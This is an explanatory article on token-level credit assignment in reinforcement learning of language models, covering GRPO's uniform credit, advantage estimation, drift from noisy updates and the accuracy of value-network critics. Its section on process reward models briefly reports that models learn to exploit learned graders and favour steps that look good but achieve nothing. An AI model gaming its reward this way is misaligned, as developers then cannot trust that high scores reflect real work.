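# Token-level credit assignment in reinforcement learning of language models, without process reward models

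## What does one reward at the end say about each token?

Token-level credit assignment is the problem of finding out which parts of a language model's answer led to the score that the whole answer received. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. For mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a simple program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that must give its result in a fixed format, such as inside a box. A rule then compares the result with the known answer, or a compiler runs test cases if the result is code, and nothing grades the reasoning that came before. With this reward and a second one for correct formatting, DeepSeek raised its model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school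 mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any information about which of the thousands of words in a correct answer deserved the credit.

### Tokens, prefixes and rollouts

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens drawn so far. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training. Two rollouts from the same prompt usually differ, and one may be right and the other wrong. The outcome reward is the single score that a finished rollout receives, here usually 1 for a correct final answer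 and 0 otherwise.

Training then changes the model's parameters θ, the numbers from which it computes its probabilities. Write s for a prefix, a for the token drawn after it, and π(a | s) for the probability that the model gave to that token. A policy-gradient method (the "policy" is the model, seen as a rule for choosing tokens) moves the parameters in proportion to

Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where the sum runs over the positions t in the rollout. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make token aₜ more probable after prefix sₜ. The weight wₜ sets how far they move, and its sign decides whether the token becomes more probable or less. A weight of zero leaves the token alone. Methods of credit assignment differ mainly in how they choose wₜ.

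### Value and advantage

In theory the right weight is the advantage, which rests on two other quantities. The value of a prefix is the reward to expect from it, averaged over all the ways in which the current model might finish the answer. When the reward is 1 or 0, the value is simply the chance of success. Q is the same expectation once a particular token has followed the prefix. In symbols, with R for the outcome reward:

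V(s) = E[R | s]

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of Q over the tokens the model might have drawn at that point, so a positive advantage means the drawn token was better than the model's average choice there. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) notes that adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same new prefix. Q(sₜ, aₜ) therefore equals V(sₜ₊₁), and the advantage of any token before the last is the change in the chance of success from one prefix to the next.

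Suppose a model solves a certain problem one time in four. It begins a rollout by restating the question, and the value stays at 0.25. It then picks a substitution that makes the algebra easy, and the value jumps to 0.95. The remaining algebra is routine, and the value rises gradually to 1 as the model reaches the right answer. Almost all the advantage lies in the few tokens that name the substitution. These are critical tokens, meaning that replacing them would greatly change the chance of reward. The advantages of all tokens in the rollout add up to the reward minus the value of the bare prompt, 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

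Real answers seem to follow roughly this pattern. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the chance of success before and after each reasoning step on part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and found that most steps changed it little or not at all. In the answer they show, one step is critical, and the model always reaches the right result after it. A decided prefix is one whose value is close to 1, as after that step, or close to 0, as after a fatal error. The model's usual continuations from such a prefix make little further difference to the reward.

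### The GRPO weight

No one can read the true value of a prefix off the model, so a training method must estimate it or do without. The most widely used way of doing without comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the method samples a group of G rollouts and scores them. If rollout i has reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean m and standard deviation d, every token of rollout i gets the weight

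wᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / d

The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The formula in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) adds a small constant to d to prevent division by zero when all the rewards are equal.

DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 16 rollouts. If four of the 16 are correct, m is 0.25 and d is about 0.43. Each token of a correct rollout then gets a weight of about +1.73, and each token of a wrong one about −0.58. If only one rollout is correct, its tokens get about +3.87 and the tokens of the other fifteen get about −0.26. Dividing by d thus gives extra weight to the rarer result in a lopsided group, a side effect that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

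The weight does not depend on the token's position t. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove this in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* for a version without the division by d. All reward arrives at the end, so the reward still to come is rᵢ at every position in the rollout. The method subtracts the same group mean m at every position, so credit is uniform, with the first token, the decisive step and the closing words all receiving rᵢ − m. The full GRPO objective also contains terms that vary by token, such as a limit on how far one update may change a token's probability, and it divides each rollout's contribution by the rollout's length, but none of these shows which tokens helped.

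Mishra and colleagues attribute the uniform weights to the reward arriving only at the end, but their proof also depends on using a single baseline (the number subtracted from the reward). If a method rewards only the final answer but subtracts a separate V(sₜ) at each position, its weights change from token to token. Removing the division by d does not make the weights vary. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a variant that subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group and does not divide, and every step of a rollout still shares one outcome advantage.

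The group mean m estimates the value of the bare prompt, so rᵢ − m estimates the sum of all the advantages in the rollout. In the illustration that sum was 0.75. Uniform credit gives the full 0.75 to every token, including those that restated the question, instead of dividing it among them. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) similarly assumes, for its analysis, that the rollout's weight is a sum of contributions from single tokens. Each token's update then combines its own contribution with those of all the other tokens, and for filler words nearly all of the update comes from the other tokens.

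### Incidental content

A token is incidental if replacing it with one of the model's usual alternatives, and letting the model finish the answer as it normally would, leaves the chance of reward unchanged. An opening phrase such as "Let me think about this" is typically incidental, and so is the choice between "so" and "therefore", or a second check of a sum that was already right. Because V(s) is the average over the model's usual alternatives, an incidental token has an advantage of zero, or in practice one too small to matter. Researchers sometimes call the reinforcement of such content hitchhiking, after genes that spread because they are near a useful one.

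The result of this test depends on the model and on the point in the answer. The word "wait" may be decoration in one answer and may begin a correction that makes another answer right. A token can also be incidental by this test and still be necessary. Once the earlier tokens have settled the outcome, for example, the model may be practically certain to write the correct final number. The answer would be wrong without that number, but its advantage is close to zero because the model would usually write it at that point anyway.

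*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, generalizes the test to the expected reward with the actual unit (a token, a step or a tool call) minus the expected reward with a substitute, both starting from the same state. Zhang stresses that the result depends on where the substitutes come from, how the run continues afterwards and what scores it. A token may look important compared with a random word but unimportant compared with the model's second choice. If the substitutes and continuations both come from the model itself, the difference is the advantage defined above.

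Giving every token the same credit can reinforce useless steps in successful rollouts and penalize good steps in failed ones. Mishra and colleagues describe a rollout that succeeds through one good step in the middle, after which training reinforces its "irrelevant preamble and filler" as strongly as that step. *TACO* (2026), which deals with models that call external tools, describes both errors. A useless tool call becomes more likely whenever the run happens to end well, while a correct call becomes less likely whenever a later one spoils the answer. These examples concern single rollouts and don't show whether the errors cancel out over many.

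### How long the answers are

In 2024, DeepSeekMath's training capped each rollout at 1,024 tokens. A year later, DeepSeek-R1's training capped rollouts at 32,768 tokens, then raised the cap to 65,536 late in the run. The caps rose because answers to harder problems had grown longer. According to Zhang, a typical solution to a problem in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, is about 500 tokens long. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports the average output lengths of five leading models of late 2025 on much harder tests, and the shortest average on the 2025 AIME is 13,000 tokens.

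Agents, i.e. models that work through a task in many turns by running commands, searching or editing files, have the longest runs. Zhang gives a range of 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, and cites one software-repair setup whose runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Some of that text is tool output, and *GEAR* (2026) describes the usual treatment, which keeps this output in the prefix as context but excludes it from the training signal. *QwenGyre* (2026), a framework for training agents on very long tasks, does the same and also excludes any text that the surrounding software put into the model's turn. In Cui and colleagues' experiments on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, the models themselves wrote 25,000 to 47,000 tokens per run on average.

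| Task | Typical tokens per rollout | Source |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | about 500 | Zhang |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 13,000–24,000 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Olympiad problems (IMOAnswerBench) | 18,000–45,000 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 22,000–77,000 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Software repair by an agent, model's own tokens | 25,000–47,000 | Cui and colleagues |
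| Agent runs, all text included | 100,000–500,000 or more | Zhang |

With 16 rollouts of 20,000 tokens each, one hard problem yields 320,000 sampled tokens and 16 yes-or-no rewards. Zhang argues that uniform credit, where every token in a run gets the same credit, is tolerable for a single answer, where few decisions matter. Over a hundred turns it becomes close to uninformative, because if one tool call at turn 3 is wrong, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty. Zhang cites an experiment in which a standard training method with a single reward per run failed to learn effective behaviour over many turns, while a method that assigned credit hierarchically succeeded. In another, agents trained with uniform credit settled into repeating themselves, which the experimenters called the "echo trap". But uniform credit does not always fail at that length. In Cui and colleagues' experiments,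 with runs of more than a hundred turns, GRPO with an added penalty for malformed tool calls raised the share of SWE-bench Verified bugs that a model fixed from 53.6% to 58.2%.

Advantage is also harder to calculate in agent runs, because a tool's reply can itself raise or lower the chance of success, e.g. when a search happens to return the right page. The change in value from one turn to the next then combines the effect of the model's action with luck in the environment. This cannot happen when the model writes an answer without tools or other outside input.

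### Value networks and process reward models

Two kinds of auxiliary model can give tokens in the same rollout different weights. A value network, or critic, takes a prefix and predicts the final reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), GRPO's predecessor, trains a critic alongside the language model on prefixes from finished rollouts, minimizing the squared difference between the predicted reward and the reward the rollout received. The prediction serves as a baseline for that prefix. According to DeepSeekMath, the critic is typically about as large as the language model, and GRPO was designed partly to avoid the memory and computation it requires. It is unclear how accurate the critic's predictions are in the middle of an answer.

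A process reward model scores each reasoning step. DeepSeekMath describes a version of GRPO that weights each token by the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. These scores are themselves rewards, so training pushes the language model towards whatever earns high scores, including steps that look good and achieve nothing. A value network instead forecasts a reward that comes from elsewhere. If its forecast is used only as a baseline, a bad forecast makes the updates noisier but doesn't change their average direction, because the effect of any number that depends only on the prefix averages out over the tokens the model might sample next. In practice, PPO also uses forecasts in place of part of the future reward, so their errors can bias the update. DeepSeek-R1's developers chose not to use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks, whether to grade steps or final answers,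 because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders in large-scale training and because retraining the grader takes a lot of computation.

Credit assignment without process reward models can therefore still use a value network. The two are more alike than their names suggest. Zhang treats process reward models as another way to divide up the final reward, and describes how Math-Shepherd, an early example, made its training labels by sampling several continuations from each step and marking the step correct if enough of them reached the right answer. Those labels are estimates of value, which the grader turns into rewards.

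## Does a token that made no difference still get reinforced?

Under uniform credit, a token that made no difference still gets reinforced in a single rollout, and Mishra and colleagues object to this. Over many rollouts the errors cancel, so the average update at such a token is zero, as it would be if the training method used the true advantage. The two kinds of credit differ in how much the updates vary around that average, which matters because the variation can add up over a long training run.

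### Why the average update is zero

Take a prefix s at which the model might write any of several tokens. Under uniform credit, a rollout that passes through s and draws token a there contributes (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s) to the update, where b is the baseline. The average of this contribution, over the tokens the model might draw and the ways it might finish the answer, is

Σₐ π(a | s) (Q(s, a) − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

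Since π ∇ log π is the same thing as ∇π, this equals

Σₐ (Q(s, a) − b) ∇π(a | s)

The probabilities of all the tokens sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients sum to 0. Any number that is the same for every token at s therefore drops out of the sum, and V(s) can replace b:

Σₐ A(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

Uniform credit thus gives the same average update as the true advantage at every prefix. If all the choices at a prefix s lead to the same chance of reward, every advantage there is zero, so the average update from that position is zero. This holds even though all tokens share the model's parameters, because the gradient covers all the parameters. However, a justified update at a decisive token can still change the model's wording elsewhere.

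The average update is exactly zero only if all the choices are equally good. In practice, the model gives a tiny probability to absurd continuations, and the average update moves a little probability from those to the usual ones, without favoring any of the usual ones over the others.

### A filler step, a decisive step, a filler step

Suppose a model answers a problem in three steps and is right half the time. It opens with "First" or "To start", then picks one of two methods, only one of which works, and finally writes "So" or "Hence" before the answer. The first and last choices don't affect whether the answer is right. The value of the prefix, at the start and after each step, is 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 in a successful rollout and 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 in a failed one. The table shows the weight on each step under three rules.

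| Rule for the weight | Successful rollout: opening, method, closing | Failed rollout: opening, method, closing |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit (reward minus 0.5) | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Reward minus V(s) | +0.5, +0.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5, 0 |
| Difference of exact values | 0, +0.5, 0 | 0, −0.5, 0 |

Only the difference of values assigns all the credit to the method. Subtracting a perfect value network's V(s) from the reward as a baseline gives the closing step no credit, but it leaves the opening with the full ±0.5. This is because the reward depends on a choice the model had not yet made when it wrote the opening.

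Under uniform credit, the updates at the two filler steps cancel for different reasons. "First" appears in as many successful rollouts as failed ones, so its +0.5 and −0.5 weights offset each other. At the closing step after the right method, every rollout succeeds, and both "So" and "Hence" always receive +0.5. But the two words share the same probability, so raising one lowers the other. Each word is reinforced as often as the model samples it, and on average neither gains.

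The updates at the method step do not cancel. Choosing the right method gets +0.5 and choosing the wrong one gets −0.5, and both updates make the right method more likely.

### The argument that one reward is enough

In *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, He, Xia and colleagues (2025) use the same identity to defend whole-answer rewards in general. They object to the usual assumption that every token except the last earns zero reward. A reader can grasp the core of an answer well before it ends, so they argue that earlier tokens must have true rewards too, even if nobody can measure them. Their theorem assumes that an answer's score is the sum of these hidden token rewards, possibly with later ones discounted by a fixed factor. Under that assumption, whole-answer scores are enough to estimate the policy gradient without bias, i.e. correctly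 on average.

The proof adds to each token's weight the rewards that earlier tokens have already earned. These rewards depend only on the prefix, so they drop out of the average update, as b did above. Past and future rewards together make up the whole score, so a token's weight becomes the average score of all complete answers that begin with the same prefix and token. The sampled rollout is one such answer, so its score is an unbiased estimate of that average, though with what He and colleagues call "an apparent margin of error". They conclude that GRPO and similar methods can already model credit at the level of tokens.

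The theorem assumes that the score is the sum of hidden rewards for individual tokens. This is harmless when the reward is 1 or 0 for the final answer, because the whole reward can always be placed on the last token. The assumption fails if the hidden rewards include something that the scorer does not check. He et al. note that wrong reasoning steps in mathematics can still lead to a correct answer. If a developer cares whether those steps are sound, the score for the final answer is not the sum of the rewards that matter, and the theorem does not apply.

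The conclusion also depends on He and colleagues' generous definition, under which an algorithm is capable of token-level modelling if its average update is correct, however much single updates vary. In the worked example, uniform credit gives the opening a weight that is off by 0.5 in every rollout, yet it still qualifies. A method that added +10 or −10 to each weight at random, with equal probability, would also qualify.

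The paper concedes much of this. It expects a separate baseline for each prefix to give smoother updates than GRPO's single baseline, particularly in reasoning tasks, where some prefixes are much more promising than others. Its second theorem shows that the difference of values in the last row of the table is a near-optimal weight for reducing noise. TRePO, the training method it proposes, estimates that difference by sampling extra answers from selected positions. So the paper's own recommendation goes beyond one response-level reward per rollout, at least in how it uses the rewards.

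He and colleagues ran no experiments with TRePO. They cite an earlier comparison on programming contest problems, in which PPO reached a pass rate of 22.4% and an iterated form of DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reached 3.2%. They attribute the gap to PPO's more efficient use of token-level information, but PPO and DPO differ in many other ways, and the comparison did not include GRPO.

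*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* argues that credit belonging to other tokens swamps the update for a filler word. This is compatible with the argument of He and colleagues, though the two seem opposed. They are right about the average update, and the swamping is a matter of variance. The open questions are how large the variance is and how much of it a better estimate would remove.

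### How much noise each method leaves

Suppose an incidental token follows an undecided prefix of value v and, for simplicity, that the baseline is also v. Under uniform credit, the token's weight is 1 − v with probability v and −v otherwise. The weight has mean zero and variance v(1 − v), or 0.25 at v = 0.5.

A Monte Carlo method estimates the value before and after the token, each as the average reward of K fresh continuations, and weights the token by the difference. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that the resulting policy gradient is unbiased for any K, even K = 1. Each estimate has variance v(1 − v)/K, so if the two are independent, their difference has variance 2v(1 − v)/K. This is twice the variance under uniform credit at K = 1, equal to it at K = 2, and 4.5 times smaller at K = 9, the number Kazemnejad and colleagues used.

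Every continuation from a prefix of value 1 earns the same reward, so both estimates equal 1 and the Monte Carlo weight is exactly zero for any K. Uniform credit still gives the token a weight of +0.5 in the worked example. This weight is constant, but the update varies because it reinforces whichever token was sampled, "So" or "Hence".

### From noise to drift

Let z be the log-odds of "First" against "To start", the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The unit of z is the logit, and at even odds z is 0. Suppose that training can change z directly and that nothing else depends on it. A rollout that draws "First" with weight w then moves z up by w/2, and one that draws "To start" moves it down by w/2. (The general factors are 1 − p and p, where p is the probability of "First".)

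Under uniform credit, w is +0.5 or −0.5, so each rollout moves z by 0.25 in a random direction, which gives a variance of 0.0625. With a step size of 1, the average over eight rollouts has a variance of 0.0625/8, or about 0.0078. The updates are independent, so their variances add, and after 100 updates z has a variance of 0.78 and a standard deviation of about 0.88 logits. With Monte Carlo differences at K = 9, the variance is 4.5 times smaller and the standard deviation is about 0.42 logits.

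A drift of 0.88 logits turns a 50:50 choice into about 71:29, and a drift of 0.42 turns it into about 60:40. If a model had many such stylistic choices, roughly a third of them would drift further than one standard deviation under either method. The reward would not explain the direction of each drift, and a second training run with different random draws would produce different habits.

The closing words also drift under uniform credit. Only half the rollouts reach the prefix after the right method, so the same arithmetic gives a drift of 0.63 logits for "So" relative to "Hence". The drift is zero under Monte Carlo differences or under the reward minus an exact V(s).

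Learning is much faster than this drift at first. Each rollout raises the log-odds of the right method by 0.25, whichever method it drew, so each update does too. The random movement of the opening has a standard deviation of 0.09 per update. Consistent movement grows in proportion to the number of updates, and random movement in proportion to the square root of that number. Drift therefore matters most for content that appears often in training and that the reward never corrects.

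The drift figures rest on several simplifications:

- The probability of "First" stays at one half when computing the size of each step. In fact the variance of a step is proportional to p(1 − p), so the drift slows as the choice becomes lopsided, and a lopsided choice is also slow to return.
- The value of the prompt stays at 0.5 for all 100 updates. If the model also learns the method step at the same step size, it succeeds about 94% of the time after 20 updates. Rewards then hardly vary, and the standard deviation after 100 updates is about 0.38 logits instead of 0.88.
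- Updates are independent, every rollout has its own fresh continuations, and training is plain gradient ascent. The optimizers that developers use rescale each step according to past gradients.
- All eight rollouts pass through the same prefix in every update. That is realistic only at the start of an answer. Deep in a rollout of 20,000 tokens nearly every prefix occurs once and never again, so cancellation has to come from similar prefixes that share parameters.

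The step size is also arbitrary. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), which studies the simpler problem of repeated choices with immediate rewards, gives each option its own adjustable number. With two options at even odds, the log-odds then move twice as far per update and both figures double. GRPO's division by the standard deviation d has a similar effect. In any group with both right and wrong answers, it makes the squared weights average exactly 1, so the figure for uniform credit becomes about 1.76. It also removes most of the decline that a rising success rate would otherwise bring, until whole groups are correct and their weights vanish. The ratio between the two methods under the same step size, about 2.1, is more informative than either number.

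### Biases from the group's own rewards

The derivation of the zero average assumed that the baseline does not depend on the token being evaluated. GRPO's group mean breaks this assumption slightly, because it includes the rollout's own reward, which the token may have influenced. *Dr. Kernel* (2026), a paper on training models to write GPU programs, derives that this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N for a group of N rollouts, a reduction of 12.5% for a group of eight and 6.25% for 16. *REINFORCE++* (2025) finds the same factor in its proof that GRPO's normalised advantage is biased for any finite group.

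Subtracting the mean of the other rollouts removes this bias. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this is equivalent to multiplying the weight by N/(N − 1), so the bias only affects scale. For GRPO with the division by d, *SocialRL* (2026), which studies training on multi-turn conversations, separates a positive rescaling of the whole gradient from a remaining error that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

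None of this reinforces incidental tokens on average. A shrinkage factor multiplies an average update that is already zero, and dividing by d doesn't change that. If the choice between "First" and "To start" has no effect on the chance of a 1-or-0 reward, it is independent of every reward in the group, and so of any weight calculated from those rewards. Subtracting the group mean also lowers the noise a little. Mishra and colleagues calculate that the variance of the centred weight is (N − 1)/N times the variance of the reward, which reduces the 0.88 logits for eight rollouts to about 0.83.

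Dividing each rollout's contribution by its length is a more serious problem, because it can consistently push the model towards or away from a choice that does not affect the reward. Suppose an answer is already certain to be correct, and the model can either stop or add a needless check that makes the rollout 10% longer. The reward is the same either way, but the shorter rollout has the larger weight per token, so training favours stopping. If the answer is certain to be wrong, the weight is negative and the shorter rollout takes the larger penalty, so training favours the check. More rollouts would not average out either effect.

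### Drift and noise in real training runs

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, isolated drift by giving every answer the same reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on its own sampled answers to GSM8K problems, with a reward of 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. The average update is then exactly zero, so the parameters form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is its present value. The model's entropy rose and fell from step to step but declined over the run, meaning that the model concentrated its probability on fewer continuations.

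They also proved that expected entropy cannot rise in such training if entropy is a concave function of the parameters (one that curves downwards) along every possible update. In the two-way choice, for example, entropy is highest when both options are equally likely, so a random move in either direction from there lowers it. It is unknown whether the concavity condition holds throughout a real network, so the proof does not guarantee the decline they observed.

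In a second experiment every answer received a reward of −1. Entropy still declined over the long run, even though the most probable answers appear most often and so are punished most. Suppose the model writes "So" nine times in ten and "Hence" otherwise. With a weight of −1, drawing "So" lowers its log-odds by 0.1, and drawing "Hence" raises them by 0.9. These changes average to zero, but the rare ones are large and make the choice more lopsided. Huang and colleagues reported this pattern, with many small increases in entropy and a few large drops.

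The two experiments resemble what uniform credit does at prefixes where the outcome is already decided. In the worked example, every closing word receives the same positive weight after the right method and the same negative weight after the wrong one. The experiments used one random seed. They also measured entropy over the whole output, so they do not show which words drifted.

Huang and colleagues found that subtracting a baseline slowed the loss of entropy in ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Runs with and without the baseline reached similar reward on the training problems. This is consistent with the drift account, since baselines reduce variance. But entropy also falls here as the model abandons wrong methods, which is desirable, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

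Noise can also make training collapse. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with several group baselines and saw runs improve for hundreds of steps, then collapse as the size of the gradient suddenly surged. They attribute this to two features of training on long answers. The gradient of a rollout is a sum over its tokens, so its variance grows with length like a random walk, and the same final reward multiplies every term. To fix this, they use a separate baseline for each position in the answer, which averages the group's rewards and gives more weight to rollouts that have accumulated larger gradients up to that position.

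To save compute, the method estimates the size of a token's gradient from the model's own probabilities. The estimate is close to zero for a token that the model was almost certain to write, and 0.5 for an even choice between two tokens. Noise therefore falls mostly on tokens where the model had real alternatives, including stylistic ones. With this baseline, groups of four rollouts matched the performance of groups of 32, and token use fell by more than 65%. The baseline depends on the prompt and the position, not on which tokens mattered, so the gain came from less noise rather than from better identification of the decisive steps.

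Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, measured what Monte Carlo credit adds to GRPO's uniform credit when training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on hard MATH problems. They cut each answer into six segments and sampled four continuations at each cut. They defined an update's efficiency as its average component in the right direction relative to its total size, including noise. The Monte Carlo update was 1.56 times as efficient as GRPO's. After equal numbers of updates, Monte Carlo credit led by 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but GRPO was ahead once the computation for the continuations was counted.

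Using one or two continuations instead of four barely changed the efficiency per update, which stayed between 1.55 and 1.63. Four continuations cut the noise in a weight to a quarter of what one leaves, but Singh and colleagues found that with four, the randomness of the continuations made up only 4% of the average squared size of the update. Most of the rest presumably came from which answers the model happened to sample. They also kept the uniform weight and added the Monte Carlo credit to it, so filler tokens kept the full noise of uniform credit.

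## How well do value networks tell which tokens mattered?

A value network gives every token its own credit without sampling any extra text. The quality of that credit depends on how accurately the network, or critic, predicts success from an unfinished answer and on how PPO turns those predictions into weights.

### From observed rewards to token advantages

PPO's critic usually starts as a copy of the language model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Training minimizes the squared error between this number and the final reward at every position in a rollout, so in a correct answer of 20,000 tokens the target is 1 at every token, both before and after the decisive step. The critic can still learn different values for different prefixes, because the prediction that minimizes the average squared error is V(s), the average reward of all rollouts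 that pass through similar prefixes.

PPO then computes how much the prediction changes at each token. Write V̂ for the critic's estimate of V:

δₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

At the last token the reward R takes the place of V̂(sₜ₊₁). Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, adds up these changes from token t onwards, with weights that shrink with distance:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. The general formula also discounts later rewards, but language model training usually omits this. At λ = 0, only the first term remains, so a token's credit is the difference between two successive predictions. At λ = 1, all the intermediate predictions cancel, and the credit is R − V̂(sₜ).

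In the three-step example of the previous section, an exact critic's value changes by 0, +0.5 and 0 over a successful rollout. GAE gives the opening 0.5λ, the method 0.5 and the closing words 0, so λ controls how much of a decisive step's credit also goes to the tokens before it. At λ = 1 the opening gets as much credit as the method and only the closing words get none, as with the reward minus V(s) in that example.

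A lower λ would always be better if the critic were exact. Real critics make mistakes, so lowering λ reduces the noise from the final reward but makes the update depend more on the critic's errors. At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, and its errors add noise but no bias. Below 1, its errors can bias the update. If the critic systematically overrates a certain kind of sentence, training will favour that kind of sentence whether or not it helps. At λ = 0, the credit for every token but the last comes entirely from the critic's predictions.

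### The audit in the VinePPO paper

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the critics from their PPO runs by sampling 256 continuations from each reasoning step and taking the average reward as the true value, with a standard error of at most 0.03. The critics looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the critic's mean squared error to the variance of the true values, so a perfect critic scores 1 and a constant guess at the mean scores 0.

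Value networks did worse on more specific tests. For DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH problems, the share of the value network's predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to 65% over training. The network often gave high values to prefixes from which the model nearly always failed, and low values to promising ones. Monte Carlo estimates were within 0.05 of the true value in 70–90% of cases throughout training.

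The 0.05 margin favors Monte Carlo estimates at prefixes whose outcome is decided or nearly so, because nine continuations almost always agree there. At a prefix with a true value of 0.5, the average of nine yes-or-no rewards can never come within 0.05, because it is a multiple of 1/9. The estimates can therefore score 70–90% only if many of the prefixes were decided or nearly so. At those prefixes, R − V̂(s) should give filler tokens a weight near zero, but a critic that predicts 0.7 where the true value is 1 gives each one a weight of 0.3.

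The critic's error also grew over the course of the answer, while the error of the Monte Carlo estimates shrank. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic can rely on memorization for early steps, which resemble its training data, but must generalize for later ones, which are more varied. The growing error is a problem for credit assignment because the decided prefixes tend to come late.

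The ranking test took five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest score to the step with the highest true value. For most of training the critic did about as well as a random pick, which is right 20% of the time, and it improved only slightly. Monte Carlo estimates found the best step with high accuracy. Some misses are weak evidence against the critic, because most steps barely change the chance of success, and which of five nearly equal steps comes out best depends partly on chance in sampling. If the test counted ties as correct, it would also have favoured Monte Carlo estimates from nine samples, which often tie because they are often exactly 0 or 1.

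The PPO runs in this comparison used λ = 1, the best setting in a search from 0.95 to 1. Their weights therefore never used the differences that the critic ranked badly, which helps explain how PPO could learn with such a critic. The audit covered models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters and answers of at most 1,024 tokens, far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

### Good predictions, poor rankings

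Explained variance combines differences in difficulty between problems with differences in quality between steps within a problem. Suppose half of the problems have a success rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, and each candidate step raises or lowers the rate by 0.1. The variance between problems is 0.16 and the variance between steps is 0.01. A critic that outputs only the average for each problem has an explained variance of 0.16/0.17, or 0.94, even though it gives every step in a problem the same score.

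Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, measured how well a critic predicts correctness both across problems and among attempts at the same problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model and its critic on mathematics, then had the critic score eight answers to each of 128 problems at various points in each answer. They used AUC, the probability that an answer that ends up correct scores higher than one that ends up wrong, where random guessing would give 0.5. After 256 tokens, the AUC across problems was 0.958, largely because the critic could tell hard problems from easy ones. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUC started near 0.5 and reached 0.84 at 4,096 tokens.

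Even a good critic may score near 0.5 early in the answer, because two attempts that have so far only restated the problem may have the same chance of success, and then no critic could rank them. Explained variance is also a better guide than the arithmetic above suggests. Across nine checkpoints of one critic, it had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the critic ranked attempts at the same problem. It can show that a critic is improving, but a high value does not show that the critic can tell steps apart.

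Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, tested whether a larger critic would do better. They kept the language model fixed and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten random seeds for each size. The error hardly changed with size but varied sharply with the seed. They argue that the design is at fault, because an ordinary critic produces its estimate in a single pass through the network, while judging a half-finished proof can take many steps of reasoning. They support this with tasks from complexity theory whose value function is probably too hard for any network of fixed depth. The theory does not show that ordinary mathematics problems are among these constructed worst cases.

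Their alternative is a critic that first writes out its reasoning and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The prompt also tells it the size and average success rate of the model it is judging. In a ranking test like the one in the VinePPO paper, it did better than an ordinary critic:

| Candidate next segments | Random pick | Ordinary critic | Critic that reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
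| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

With eight candidates, the ordinary critic still does about 1.6 times as well as a random pick, although Shan and colleagues describe its accuracy as falling towards chance as the number of candidates grows. The better critic is also unreliable, since it misses the best of eight segments two times in three.

### Repairing the critic

Researchers who kept the critic have mostly blamed its training. In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance traced PPO's failure on long answers to two standard choices. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which scores finished answers and so gives misleading values for unfinished ones. They also often set λ to 0.95, which multiplies a reward 100 tokens away by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If the critic's training targets use the same λ, it learns mostly from its own earlier predictions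 and hardly at all from the reward.

VAPO trains the critic for a while before the language model starts to change, and uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets. For the language model's weights it lets λ depend on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

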